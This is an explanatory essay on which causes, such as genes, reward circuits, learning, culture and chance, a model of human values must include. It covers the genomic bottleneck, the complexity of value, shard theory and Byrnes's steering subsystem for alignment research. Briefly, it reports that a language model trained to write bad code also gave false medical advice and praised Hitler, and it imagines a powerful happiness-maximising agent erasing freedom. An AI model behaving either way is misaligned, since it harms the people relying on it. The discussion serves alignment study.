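# Which Causes a Model of the Origins of Human Values Must Include

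## What does it mean to say that something generates human values?

Human values are the things people care about, such as their children, fairness, comfort, God, a good meal or a reputation for honesty. Psychologists, anthropologists, geneticists and neuroscientists have traced these values to genes, bodily needs, upbringing, schooling, custom, climate and accident. More recently, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, have argued that a small set of "generators", which the genome mostly fixes, turns a person's experience into that person's values.

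Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, gave two practical reasons for studying the origins of human values in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about the field. The modest reason is that anyone who wants an AI to match human values should know what those values are and how they arise. The ambitious one is that the best way to give an AI such values may be to rerun, as far as possible, the process that produced them in people. Pope compares this with copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a copyist can, but a copyist who works with brush and paint also reproduces the texture and the smell, which the photographer never thought to record. He worries about missing the part of human values that nobody knows to ask for. *Reward Function Design*, a guide for researchers on the same problem, adds that human social instincts seem to prove that there is a recipe for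 agents who are not ruthless. How much of that recipe an engineer would have to copy depends on which causes are part of it.

### Value, reward, drive, preference and norm

A woman might like sweet things, be fond of the honey cake her grandmother used to bake, and believe that a host must feed her guests. All three matter to her, but each came to matter in a different way.

The liking for sweetness came with her body. Newborns meet the taste of sucrose with a pleased expression and bitter or sour tastes with an aversive one, according to *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*. In a study at the Pennsylvania Hospital that *First Bites* describes, newborns who could drink for five minutes took nearly three times as much sugar solution as water. An innate drive is a built-in tendency of this kind: the nervous system finds certain states rewarding or aversive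 before anyone has taught it to. (The word has another use in psychology. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, mean by a drive the gap between the body's present state and the state it needs, as when an animal is short of water.)

A reward is a signal received on a particular occasion. For example, when sugar reaches a person's tongue, the brain's response strengthens whatever she did just before. The reward function is the rule that assigns such signals to states or events. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from rewards and penalties. In AI, a programmer writes the reward function by hand. Juechems and Summerfield point out that in nature nobody awards an animal points for eating an apple, so the animal must work out from the taste that the apple was good. A person's reward function is therefore inside the person, and a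 theory of where values come from has to account for it too.

Her love of the cake needs a different explanation, since no gene specifies honey cake. She often ate it in company she loved, and now she cares about the cake itself, keeps the recipe and would not want it changed, even to improve it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, explains this step using reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which arrives in the moment, and a value function, which rates each state by the rewards likely to follow from it. He suggests that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The feeling attached to the concept may be how the brain stores the rating. Research on food fits the first part of this account. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward,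 body weight and obesity* treats taste as an unlearned reward whose value can change as a person comes to associate a flavour with its effects after the meal. *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* describes an experiment in which infants whose mothers had drunk carrot juice in late pregnancy or early lactation accepted carrot-flavoured cereal more readily at weaning.

Sotala calls his definition preliminary, and I use a looser one here, in which a value is something a person cares about, as shown by their judgements, choices and reflection. Reflection matters because people do not endorse everything that motivates them. Pope observes that a programmer would not mind a pill that changed which computer language she was best at, while people do want to remain good. By that test, the woman's duty to her guests is more clearly a value than her sweet tooth, which she might gladly lose.

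A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, which is less than a value involves. Economists can work with preferences without knowing the reasons for the choices. Sotala uses a task for small children, "Less Is More", to show how choices can mislead an observer about values. A child may point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and knows that she will receive the tray she did *not* point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five and get the two. An observer who saw only their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Choices are evidence about values, but they also reflect poor self-control, habit and error.

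"A host must feed her guests" is a moral norm as well as her belief. A moral norm is a rule that the members of a community expect one another to follow. This one existed before she was born, and a neighbour may obey it without caring about it. It becomes one of her values when she adopts it as her own, usually through parents, peers and schools, a process that social scientists call socialisation. Her feelings are one sign that this has happened. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) notes that the values behind moral judgements appear to work more viscerally than other values, and to influence how people feel about a choice apart from what they think of it. She is ashamed when a visitor arrives and her cupboard is empty, even if the visitor has already eaten.

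### The process and its inputs

A compact way to keep track of all these influences is to write a person's values as the output of a process:

V = F(G, E, C, chance)

V stands for the values and G for the genes. E is the physical surroundings, from the womb to the climate and the food supply. C is the culture, meaning information that affects behaviour and passes between people by social learning. Chance covers accidents, from the random wiring of neurons to who sat at the next desk in school. F is the entire process of growth and learning that turns these into someone who cares about things. Nobody can write F out, so the formula alone can't be used to predict values. It is useful because anyone who proposes a cause has to say where it enters.

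A generator is a part of this process that the person does not learn from the environment. The usual candidates are innate drives and learning rules, and a second line shows how they are supposed to work over time:

v(t+1) = L(v(t), x(t), r(x(t)))

Here v(t) is what the woman cares about at a given moment, and x(t) is what happens to her then, including the state of her body. The reward function r turns the event into a signal, and the learning rule L uses both the event and the signal to revise what she cares about. In this model, r and L are the generators. They come from G and are already at work before she eats her first slice of cake. The events are input, and come from E, C and chance. The model simplifies real brains, in which r may itself change with age. Children like stronger sweet and salty tastes than adults do, and the difference fades only in adolescence.

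Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* presents a version of this division by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety. He splits the brain into a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and issues the training signals. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, can do little at birth and learns from experience. Squirrels and humans have learning subsystems with largely the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another because their steering subsystems issue different training signals. According to the essay, the details of the theory are far from validated. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* makes the same division, between a reward function (pain is bad, eating when hungry is good) and a learning algorithm that shapes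 motivations to fit it.

The formula F treats its four arguments alike, so nothing in it makes the genetic part the generator. If we hold G fixed, F turns experience into values, which is the view in the alignment proposals. If we hold C fixed instead, F turns newborns with different genes into adults with different values, so a student of hospitality could equally call the custom the generator and the baby the input. There are reasons to call the genetic part the generator. The genome is in place before learning starts, people share nearly all of it, and it is small enough that the alignment researcher John Wentworth has tried to estimate from its size how much it can build in. But culture is more than raw material, because it carries what earlier people valued, and it presumably accounts for much of the difference between Stone Age and modern values.

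It can also be hard to tell which argument of F a cause belongs to. The investigators at the Pennsylvania Hospital retested 131 of their 151 infants at six months, and those whose parents had been giving them sweetened water drank more of the sugar solution than the others. Experience may have altered an innate liking, but the parents chose whether to sweeten the water, and parents who like sweet things may pass on both the habit and the genes. Intervention studies, in which researchers control the exposure, are a better guide. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* summarises a systematic review that found ten such studies. In seven of them, early exposure to sweetness had no effect on what children later ate. The studies differed too much to settle the matter, but they give little reason to think that the basic liking depends on early diet.

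### Simple generators and complex values

Many alignment researchers also hold the complexity of value thesis, which says that human values have no short description. This seems at first to rule out any short list of generators. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. The letters "ab" repeated a million times have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a page of random letters has high complexity because a program that prints it has to contain nearly the whole page.

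*Complexity of value* (Yudkowsky, 2016) argues for the thesis from William Frankena's list of things many people value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, adventure and good reputation. Yudkowsky argues that we can shorten the list by treating freedom, say, as a means to happiness only while the pursuit of happiness is weak. An agent with little power might give people some freedom because it makes them happier, but a very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would fill the world with brains at maximum happiness and leave no freedom. If we would see that as a loss, we value freedom for its own sake and not only as a means to happiness.

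He also argues by counting that most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description. He says fewer than 1 in 1,024 would compress to 990 bytes, but the true share is far smaller, about 1 in 10^24, because ten bytes are 80 bits. Values, however, come from a process with a good deal of structure, not from random draws, so this argument is less relevant to them than it seems, and Frankena's list is the stronger support.

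The thesis and the generators are compatible all the same. If K(·) is the length of the shortest description, then, up to a small constant,

K(V) ≤ K(F) + K(G, E, C, chance)

However short F and G are, V can be very long if the rest of the input is long. For example, ten lines of code can sort a list of names. Given the unsorted telephone directory of a large city, that program returns an alphabetical directory that no short program could have produced without the input. Similarly, a few drives and a learning rule, acting on twenty years of experience, could produce values too long to write down on a page.

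Yudkowsky's thesis is compatible with this. It concerns an AI that must be complete without any further observation of humans, and he sums it up as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". A generator is a meta solution because it is a rule for deriving values from data. He imagines a very small program that finds something like human values by re-running evolution and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so such a program would make human values simple in the strict sense. Yudkowsky excludes it by limiting his thesis to feasible and acceptable methods, since the program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would be monstrous.

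However, any detail the generators lack has to come from the input, and the input has to be right. According to a companion thesis, the fragility of value, a description of human values with a small part missing may lose nearly everything. LessWrong compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number correctly. If so, a learner with human drives but a very unhuman childhood might end up with values no person would recognise.

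### Three things a model may set out to explain

Whether a model can omit a cause depends on whether it is meant to explain the values that all humans share, the differences between societies, or the differences between individuals. A cause can be indispensable for explaining one of these and irrelevant to another.

Without a nervous system, nobody would value anything, so any account of shared human values must include it. But it cannot explain why one woman kept her grandmother's recipe while her sister threw it out, because both sisters have a nervous system. Statistically, a factor that is the same for everybody has zero variance, so it accounts for none of the variance in anything else.

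Taste for sugar shows the same thing with a single gene. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced the indifference to a defect in the cat's genome. The sweetness receptor is made of two proteins, and in cats the gene for one of them no longer works, as *Cats and Carbohydrates* explains. Cats cannot tell sugar water from plain water, and lions carry the same defect. Having a working gene helps explain why humans like cake and cats do not, but not why one person likes cake more than another when both have a working copy. Different versions of a working gene could explain that difference. Li and colleagues drew on research in mice in which variants of the sweet-receptor genes predicted low sugar intake. Pope also expects people to differ in how strongly their reward circuitry responds to sugar.

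Whether culture explains a difference in values depends on which people we compare. The rule that a host must feed her guests can explain a difference between two societies if only one of them has it, but it cannot explain a difference between neighbours in a village where everyone follows it. The grandmother's baking may explain why the woman loves honey cake and the man next door does not, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between two countries, since both have many grandmothers with their own recipes.

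Much confusion about nature and nurture comes from switching between these targets without noticing. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences in one population at one time, so it concerns differences between individuals. High heritability does not show that a value is universal, and genes can contribute to a value even when its heritability is low. If every villager had the same genes for liking sweetness, for example, the heritability of that liking in the village would be zero.

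## How does the size of the genome limit what is built in?

The genome is the only one of the four inputs to F whose size anyone can count. A human egg or sperm carries about three billion base pairs of DNA. In a recorded talk, *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, John Wentworth used the size of the genome to estimate how complicated the generators of human values can be. He argues that the genome is small, and that much of it builds bodies or does the same work in species as distant as plants, so the rest has room for only a modest number of generators that a person does not learn from the environment. A listener put the result at "tens or hundreds of things on the order of a fuzzy face detector", and Wentworth did not dispute this description in his reply.

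Humans seem to have a fuzzy face detector very early, a circuit that responds to anything with roughly the layout of a face. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists recognizing face-like objects in the womb among the tasks that development seems to hard-code, along with newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning* that monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, although each individual still has to learn whose face is whose.

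### From base pairs to detectors

Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* begins with the simplest count, which puts the human genome at 775 megabytes. Each base pair can take four values, so it holds 2 bits, and 3.1 billion base pairs hold 6.2 billion bits. Everyone has two versions of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

Much of the human genome can mutate without harm. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of it, or about 78 megabytes. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky discusses his earlier calculation that selection could maintain only about 25 megabytes. Copying errors damage the genome in every generation, and selection removes the damage only when its carriers fail to reproduce. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive, selection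 has picked one child in eight, which amounts to 3 bits of information. Yudkowsky based his figure on a limit of this kind. He came to doubt the figure when Wei Dai rewrote his simulation and got results that, if they hold generally, would allow the entire genome to be meaningful.

Nobody has a comparable figure for the share of the genome that generates values. The genome has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), and many of those active in the brain are also active elsewhere, so there is no separate set of brain genes to measure. The figures in the table below are a reconstruction, not Wentworth's own. The last two rows rest on assumptions that show what his conclusion would require.

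Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used 1,973 numbers to generate a network that recognises handwritten digits. At 32 bits each, those numbers fill about 8 kilobytes, which can serve as the table's estimate of the size of a crude visual detector.

| Part of the genome | Size | Detectors of 8 kB that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 775 MB | about 97,000 |
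| The tenth that selection preserves | 78 MB | about 9,700 |
| A tenth of that, assumed specific to the brain | 7.8 MB | about 970 |
| A tenth of that, assumed to concern motivation | 0.78 MB | about 97 |

"Tens or hundreds" is therefore a fair answer if both assumptions are about right. If motivation takes up most of the brain-specific sequence, the answer is closer to a thousand. Byrnes's steering subsystem is the best-developed proposal for what these generators are, and he estimates its size at thousands of lines of pseudocode. A few thousand lines of forty characters would fill one or two hundred kilobytes, which fits easily into the last row. He bases his estimate on what the hypothalamus and brainstem do, so it gives some independent support to the view that the generators are small.

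### What the bound applies to

The inequality for the complexity of values in the previous section put all four inputs together. To isolate the genome's contribution, we can treat the other inputs as already known:

K(V | E, C, chance) ≤ K(G) + c

The vertical bar means "given". If we had a complete record of a woman's surroundings, her culture and the accidents of her life, the extra information needed to derive her values would be no longer than her genome plus a constant c for the program that simulates growth and learning. This limits the generators but not K(V), because the record to the right of the bar covers her whole life and can be very long.

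Wentworth also distinguishes values from their generators. When a commenter objected that many values are cultural, he replied that this was plausible but hardly affects the argument, because culture, like the rest of the environment, reaches the learner from outside.

This reading of the inequality is correct, but it shows how little the inequality assumes. The inequality would hold for a species whose members took every value from their elders, and also for one whose members all grew up to want the same things whatever happened to them. We cannot infer from a small K(G) which of these species humans resemble more.

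The model must also include chance as a cause. Without it, we can derive the range of values that people with a given genome and upbringing might have, but not the values of one person. Wentworth claims only that an AI with the right generators and human-like data should recover human values up to the ordinary variation between people in similar environments. *Lost in translation* explains why that variation should be large. Brains can be alike only as far as the genome, the environment and their interaction specify them identically. The genome has about 6 × 10^9 bits, while even a conservative estimate of the number of synapses in the brain is 10^14, so much of the brain's functional architecture has to differ from one person to the next. Wentworth's estimate is therefore better suited to explaining which values humans share than why individuals, even two sisters, have different ones.

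### The thyroid objection

A commenter on the talk objected to Wentworth discarding genes for "mere biology". The commenter argued that even a gene that helps build the thyroid can affect values, because thyroid disorders alter people's moods, and their moods alter the values they express. The commenter also expected to have different values if their eyes saw ultraviolet light, their skin felt no pain, or their adolescence lasted two days instead of five years.

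The general bound still holds, since K(G) includes the genes for the thyroid. The estimate of tens or hundreds is less secure, because it depends on leaving such genes out. One possible defence is that the body affects the learner through experience. In the learning equation of the previous section, a sore knee is part of x(t), and an engineer could supply the signal as data without copying the knee. This defence works for pain and colour vision, but not for the length of adolescence, which affects how the learning rule L operates over the years and so belongs with the generators. Even for the knee, the defence requires data that record what it is like to have a body, and the text and video on which engineers usually train AI systems contain little of that.

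A working thyroid, like the nervous system, helps explain the values all humans share, but not why two healthy people have different values. But a thyroid disorder may explain why one woman has stopped caring about things her sister still loves.

### Short codes, decoders and computing time

A short stretch of code can have large effects. One broken gene is enough to make every cat indifferent to sugar. Zador's example rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size. Human programmers can write similarly compact code. A commenter on *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, an essay comparing organisms with software, mentions .kkrieger, a shooting game with detailed textures, several weapons and a full soundtrack in under 100 kilobytes. The 0.78 megabytes in the last row of the table could hold eight such games. So even if the generators are short, an engineer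 who gets a few bytes wrong may end up with a very different agent.

Other readers of the essay objected that DNA means nothing without a cell to interpret it. Lizard DNA in a human egg and womb would probably not build a lizard. On this view, the genome's size understates an organism's complexity because it doesn't include the decoder. The inequality includes the decoder in c.

One reply uses the computer game Minecraft, which builds landscapes from a short number called a seed. To get a particular arrangement of blocks that takes 100 bits to specify, a player has to search through about 2^100 seeds. The landscapes look complicated, but generating them from a seed adds no useful design. The same is true of protein folding, which is hard to simulate, yet random DNA gives useless proteins. By contrast, a brain that learns for decades can end up with far more useful information than its DNA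 contained.

The same commenter compares the genome to a note that a spy passes to his handler. If the note contains only the number 85, an officer who intercepts it can't tell what it means, but she knows that the spy hasn't told his superiors very much. Similarly, the genome has around 25,000 genes for the whole body, which limits how many specific connections it can build into a brain. The commenter's example is a connection that makes a malnourished animal burn less energy to keep warm. Chemistry makes this connection no more likely than countless useless ones, so some stretch of DNA has to specify it.

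I find this convincing for organisms. All cells use much the same chemistry, so c probably contains little about specifically human values. An engineer working in silicon, however, starts without this chemistry and has to replace whatever part of it matters.

Description length also doesn't measure the computation needed to unfold the description. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* accepts the size of the genome as roughly the upper limit for human values, apart from history and social context, but only for a computer that can simulate whole societies, atom by atom if necessary. For an AI with less computing power, it estimates that a usable description would take between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes. The low end comes from zoos, where a keeper can look after a species with the help of perhaps twenty volumes, each a thousand pages long, on zookeeping and veterinary medicine. The high end allows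 a hundred volumes on each of a hundred subjects. These are rough guesses, and a zoo is a low standard for the treatment of humans, but even the low end is larger than the part of the genome that selection preserves.

### The genomic bottleneck

Neuroscientists run into the same shortage of space when they ask how a genome can build a brain. Zador assumes 10^11 neurons with a thousand synapses each, which makes 10^14 connections. Picking out one target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold. Evolution therefore has to compress whatever it builds in, and Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has room for a complete wiring list. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a table of all possible connections among its 302 neurons needs about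 9 × 10^4 bits, while its genome can hold about 2 × 10^8.

Zador still argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, in the form of rules for wiring the brain. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Constructive connectomics* adds that a wiring list overstates the information a brain needs. A naive list for a mouse would fill about 10 terabytes, but it allows for many arrangements that growth could never produce. Dividing cells leave chemical gradients that growing nerve fibres can follow. The genome is thus too small to hold a detailed wiring list, but its size does not settle how much behaviour a good set of rules can produce.

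We may not be able to work out those rules by studying one gene at a time. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose in *The Genomic Code* that the genome is a compressed generative model of the organism, which development decodes. Most traits would then depend on many genes together, and most genes would affect many traits. If that is right, we can set an upper limit on the total size of the generators, but we cannot separate the genes for values from the rest.

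Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether compression on this scale can preserve useful abilities. They gave every neuron in an artificial network a short binary label, a rough analogue of the molecules that mark real neurons. A much smaller network, the "genome", took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to its connections, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated this cycle 500 times. In the digit task, the genome's 1,973 numbers replaced the large network's 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The resulting network recognised 94% of the digits before any further training, against about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression it recognised 79%. On colour photographs, accuracy was 76% at 92-fold compression, against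 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

The compressed networks started well but then learned no faster than others. The "genome" from the digit task slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better. The compressed version did as well as a direct copy of all the connections, and it did better when the researchers transferred only the first layers. The most suggestive result came from a simulated cheetah that earned reward for running forward. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to tumble or slide on its back. With a network that had passed through the bottleneck, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

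Later work has extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome encodes a probability distribution for each connection, so that one genome can produce many different brains, as it does in identical twins. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied compression to recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, and found solutions to two tasks that were far more compact but worked equally well. Without the bottleneck, the connections within each module were harder to compress for the easier task than for the harder one. The amount of wiring in a trained network is evidently a poor guide to how much a genome would need to specify.

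These experiments make it more believable that a few megabytes of genetic information could build in many abilities. They are weaker evidence about values, because the programmers supplied the correct labels, the game score and the cheetah's reward for speed, so the artificial genome never had to encode a reward function. Shuvaev and colleagues also trained the genome with a method that feeds what each generation learned back into it. Real evolution cannot do this, though they argue that the net effect is similar.

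It remains unclear why the human genome is so small. Some lungfish have a genome more than forty times as large, so ours could have been longer. Zador suggests that a tight limit may be an advantage because it favours general rules over solutions that fit one set of circumstances. Wentworth thinks that optimisation compresses information by default. If fixing 30 of a network's 100 parameters is enough for a task, the other 70 can take any value, and such solutions will greatly outnumber those that need all 100. A listener doubted that real learning is equally likely to pick any solution, and Wentworth cited experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which ordinary training came close to this. The bound depends only on the genome's size, whatever the reason for it.

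### Do values have to be low-dimensional?

Some alignment researchers think the bottleneck is what makes human values learnable. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a reward function from behaviour. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of a situation, such as warmth, company and food. Abbeel and Ng proved that an observer can come within ε of the demonstrator's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, after m demonstrations, if

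m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ)

Here γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, ten features require about 120 million demonstrations, and a thousand features require about 21 billion. The argument is that nobody could learn values from 21 billion demonstrations. But if evolution compressed motivation into a few dimensions, the task may be feasible. The inconsistency of human values would then be a hopeful sign, because lossy compression tends to produce inconsistency.

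The formula does not support such a strong conclusion. Abbeel and Ng showed that this many demonstrations are *enough*, but an observer may need far fewer. The calculation also assumes that the features are known, although finding out which features people care about is a large part of the problem.

Supporters of the argument also point to language models. A model trained to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice and praising Hitler, and one or a few directions in its internal activity can control all of this. But these directions work because the rest of the model already contains what it has learned about goodness. A model may well have a single direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one 16-bit number. A defender of the argument conceded this and offered a looser limit, arguing that a model with eight billion parameters,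 at one byte each, has some decent approximation of goodness somewhere in its 8 gigabytes, which is about ten times the size of the human genome.

The most important reply is that a simple reward function can still produce complicated values, in both brains and AIs, if the training data are complicated. Any effective learning algorithm also needs a bias toward simple solutions, so even if human values are fairly simple, the genome's small size might not be the cause.

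The low-dimensional view makes a testable prediction. If about ten dimensions account for most of what people value, a model that learns from their choices between pairs of options should improve quickly and then level off after roughly 150 comparisons. Such a result would make it easier to predict how people weigh things they already understand, but it would not show how long the description of each dimension must be for a learner starting from nothing.

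## What can genes specify directly, and what must a brain learn?

Even a genome with unlimited room might be unable to build in a fear of death. In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who worked with Pope, argued that genes cannot refer directly to concepts that a brain learns only after birth, a claim called information inaccessibility. If this is correct, no gene makes people love their families by detecting thoughts about family, and the love must come from simpler inherited mechanisms together with what people learn.

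Turner starts with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will presumably learn what a tree is, so the engineer might reward it for every tree it believes exists. But that requires code that finds the concept of a tree inside the trained network, and nobody can say before training which parts of the network will encode it. Genes are in the same position, because they must be in place before the brain has learned anything.

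People probably store their concepts of death, family and fraud in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Turner takes the cortex's fine wiring to be more or less random at birth, so two people would store the same concept in different cells. Even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person. A circuit laid down before birth needs a predictable place to connect to, and the concept of death has no such place. The sense organs do provide predictable places, since the nerve cells of the retina lie in much the same place in everybody. Turner therefore accepts that genes could wire a detector for cute faces to the retina and have it trigger a reward. He concludes that genes shape values through fairly simple means, such as sensory detectors, reward circuits, the general layout of the brain and the settings of its learning rules.

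On this view, genes cannot prewire a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about seeking power, cheating on a partner or being swindled, or whether someone else has higher status. Turner himself had assumed that genes could reward the thought of helping a friend. He accepts that genes influence such things. They help to build the entire adult brain, including its concept of death, just as programmers indirectly produce everything in a trained network. He denies only that genes can prewire a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death.

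In an appendix he puts the matter as a trilemma, in which at least one statement must be true:

1. There is a way round the problem that would also work for AI, and evolution found it.
2. Evolution found a way round the problem, but engineers cannot copy it.
3. Genes cannot refer directly to most of the interesting things that happen in a mind.

Turner chose the third option and firmly rejected the first two. His subjective estimate of the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events started below 4%, rose to about 8% after he talked to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and fell to 3% after he read about a 1950s dispute over instinct. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate. Daniel Lehrman objected that earlier research by Kuo had traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg, and that the word "innate" had stopped people from looking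 for such causes.

### Finding a concept without knowing its address

Genes might enable a circuit to find a concept in the brain without specifying its exact location. If every brain puts edge detectors in one place, shape detectors in a second and the concept of a person in a third, the circuit could look for "person" at a fixed distance from the others. Turner replies that functional areas develop very differently in people blind from birth, so such a circuit would look in the wrong place, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. One reader thought this argument hasty, since the location of brain activity is weak evidence of the computation behind it.

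Another commenter proposed that genes could locate a learned concept by using examples. Suppose the genome contained crude versions of ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, an inherited mechanism could find the cells that responded most strongly to all ten, wherever they were. A similar mechanism could find the concept of death by looking for something that follows grave illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. These features would only need to distinguish death from the brain's other concepts, not define it exactly.

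Pope doubted that this works for anything as abstract as death. Children often have to learn from adults that a dead person isn't asleep or far away, and he would expect a built-in aversion to appear as soon as they had the concept. People also have a reason to avoid death without any special gene, because death prevents them from getting whatever else they want. The commenter conceded that the fear could arise this way, but still thought a search by example was possible.

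Turner agrees that a search by example is possible, but he gives it little weight because similar schemes for AI usually look plausible and then fail when tried. His argument is therefore strong against fixed wiring but weaker against a search by example, where it depends on how closely brains resemble those AI systems.

### Shard theory

If genes cannot directly specify most values, something else must explain why people have such similar values. Pope and Turner's explanation is shard theory, published in 2022. In this theory, a person's values are made up of many shards, which are learned influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts.

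The theory begins with hard-coded reward circuits that respond to simple things such as sugar on the tongue. It adds reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning. In self-supervised learning, the brain gradually builds a model of the world by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. Pope told AXRP that most of human cognition comes from prediction and a comparatively small amount of reinforcement then directs it.

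When the woman who loves honey cake was a baby, she sucked on a pouch of juice, and the sugar set off an inherited reward circuit. The reward strengthened the link between seeing the pouch and moving her hand. The next time a pouch lay within reach, she grabbed it, and this habit was the beginning of a juice shard.

Meanwhile she is learning to predict the world. Once she finds out that a pouch still exists when it is behind the sofa, the shard can respond to a pouch she only imagines, and she crawls round to look for it. Things that regularly come before a reward, such as the smell of her grandmother's kitchen, become rewarding themselves. Later rewards from company, praise and being fed build other shards, some about her grandmother and some about how to treat guests.

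By the time she is forty, guests are coming on Saturday and she has to choose between baking the cake and buying one. Pope and Turner describe the choice as a kind of bidding, in which each active shard pushes for some plans and against others. They put this in words, but the simplest way to write it is as a weighted sum:

score(plan) = a₁b₁(plan) + a₂b₂(plan) + a₃b₃(plan)

Here a is how active a shard is in the current context and b is its bid. Suppose that her attachment to the cake has activity 0.6 and bids 3 for baking and 0 for buying. Her sense of hospitality has activity 0.9 and bids 3 for baking and 2 for buying. Her wish to rest has activity 0.5 and bids −4 for baking and 0 for buying. Baking scores 1.8 + 2.7 − 2.0 = 2.5 and buying scores 1.8, so she bakes. If she has slept badly, her wish to rest might have activity 0.9. Baking then scores only 0.9, so she buys a cake. The numbers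 are invented, but the example shows how the same values can lead to different choices.

Sugar started the process, but it hardly enters into her decision. Reward trained her to care about the cake, and she now cares about the cake itself. Turner makes the same point about wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward circuits. Many people would refuse it, so they cannot simply be trying to maximise reward. If she had grown up with chocolate and never tasted honey, the same reward circuit would have helped produce a different attachment. In terms of the formula F, shard theory uses a short list of generators to explain what people share, and attributes most of the content of their values to environment and culture.

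The lamprey, a jawless fish, has a similar bidding system. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes how separate regions of its brain handle hunting, mating, fleeing and clinging to rocks. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, which holds all these behaviours in check and releases the one with the strongest signal. This is evidence that brains can decide by competition, but it doesn't show where the competitors come from, and in the lamprey each region is specialised for a particular behaviour.

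*Shard Theory* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local than the theory suggests. A rat experiment that Pope discusses points to another gap. Researchers squirted intensely salty water into rats' mouths until the rats avoided the apparatus that delivered it. They then injected the rats with a substance that mimics the bodily effects of severe salt shortage, and the rats immediately went to the apparatus and tried to get salt from it.

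The apparatus had only ever given these rats negative rewards, so a learning rule that only strengthens or weakens past behaviour would have kept them away. Pope and Byrnes both propose that rats inherit a predictor for the taste of salt. During a rat's life, this predictor learns which things precede the taste. When the body runs short of salt, an inherited circuit makes those things attractive. Pope calls the result a learned pointer. The genome contains nothing about laboratory apparatus, but it can set up a predictor that learns to respond to it. Accepting this explanation means conceding quite a lot to the first option in Turner's trilemma, at least for things with a distinctive taste.

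### How innate drives could attach to learned concepts

Byrnes built his account of social life on predictors of this kind. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The essay in Asterisk describes a similar proposal, from about 2016, that evolution built many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. Byrnes's particular difficulty is what philosophers call symbol grounding. A man is pleased when Jun tells him that Xiu finds him cute, but his steering subsystem has no cells for Jun, Xiu or cuteness, and his learning subsystem represents all three as unlabeled patterns.

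*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes published in 2024, approaches the problem through spiders. The brainstem contains crude detectors, one of which responds to small scuttling things. It fires at harmless centipedes and misses a dangerous spider that sits still. Next to it Byrnes places a short-term predictor, a group of cells that learns to anticipate the detector's alarm from whatever is going on in the cortex. A standard learning rule for such a predictor is

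p = w · c and Δw = η(s − p)c

where c is the activity in the cortex, w the strength of the connections, p the prediction, s the signal from the brainstem and η the learning rate. Take the simplest case, in which c is 1 whenever someone thinks of a spider, s is 1 when the alarm sounds, w starts at 0 and η is 0.5. After one spider the prediction is 0.5, after two it is 0.75, and after three it is 0.875. When a friend then says that there is a spider behind you, the thought alone produces a prediction of 0.875, and your heart races although your eyes have seen nothing.

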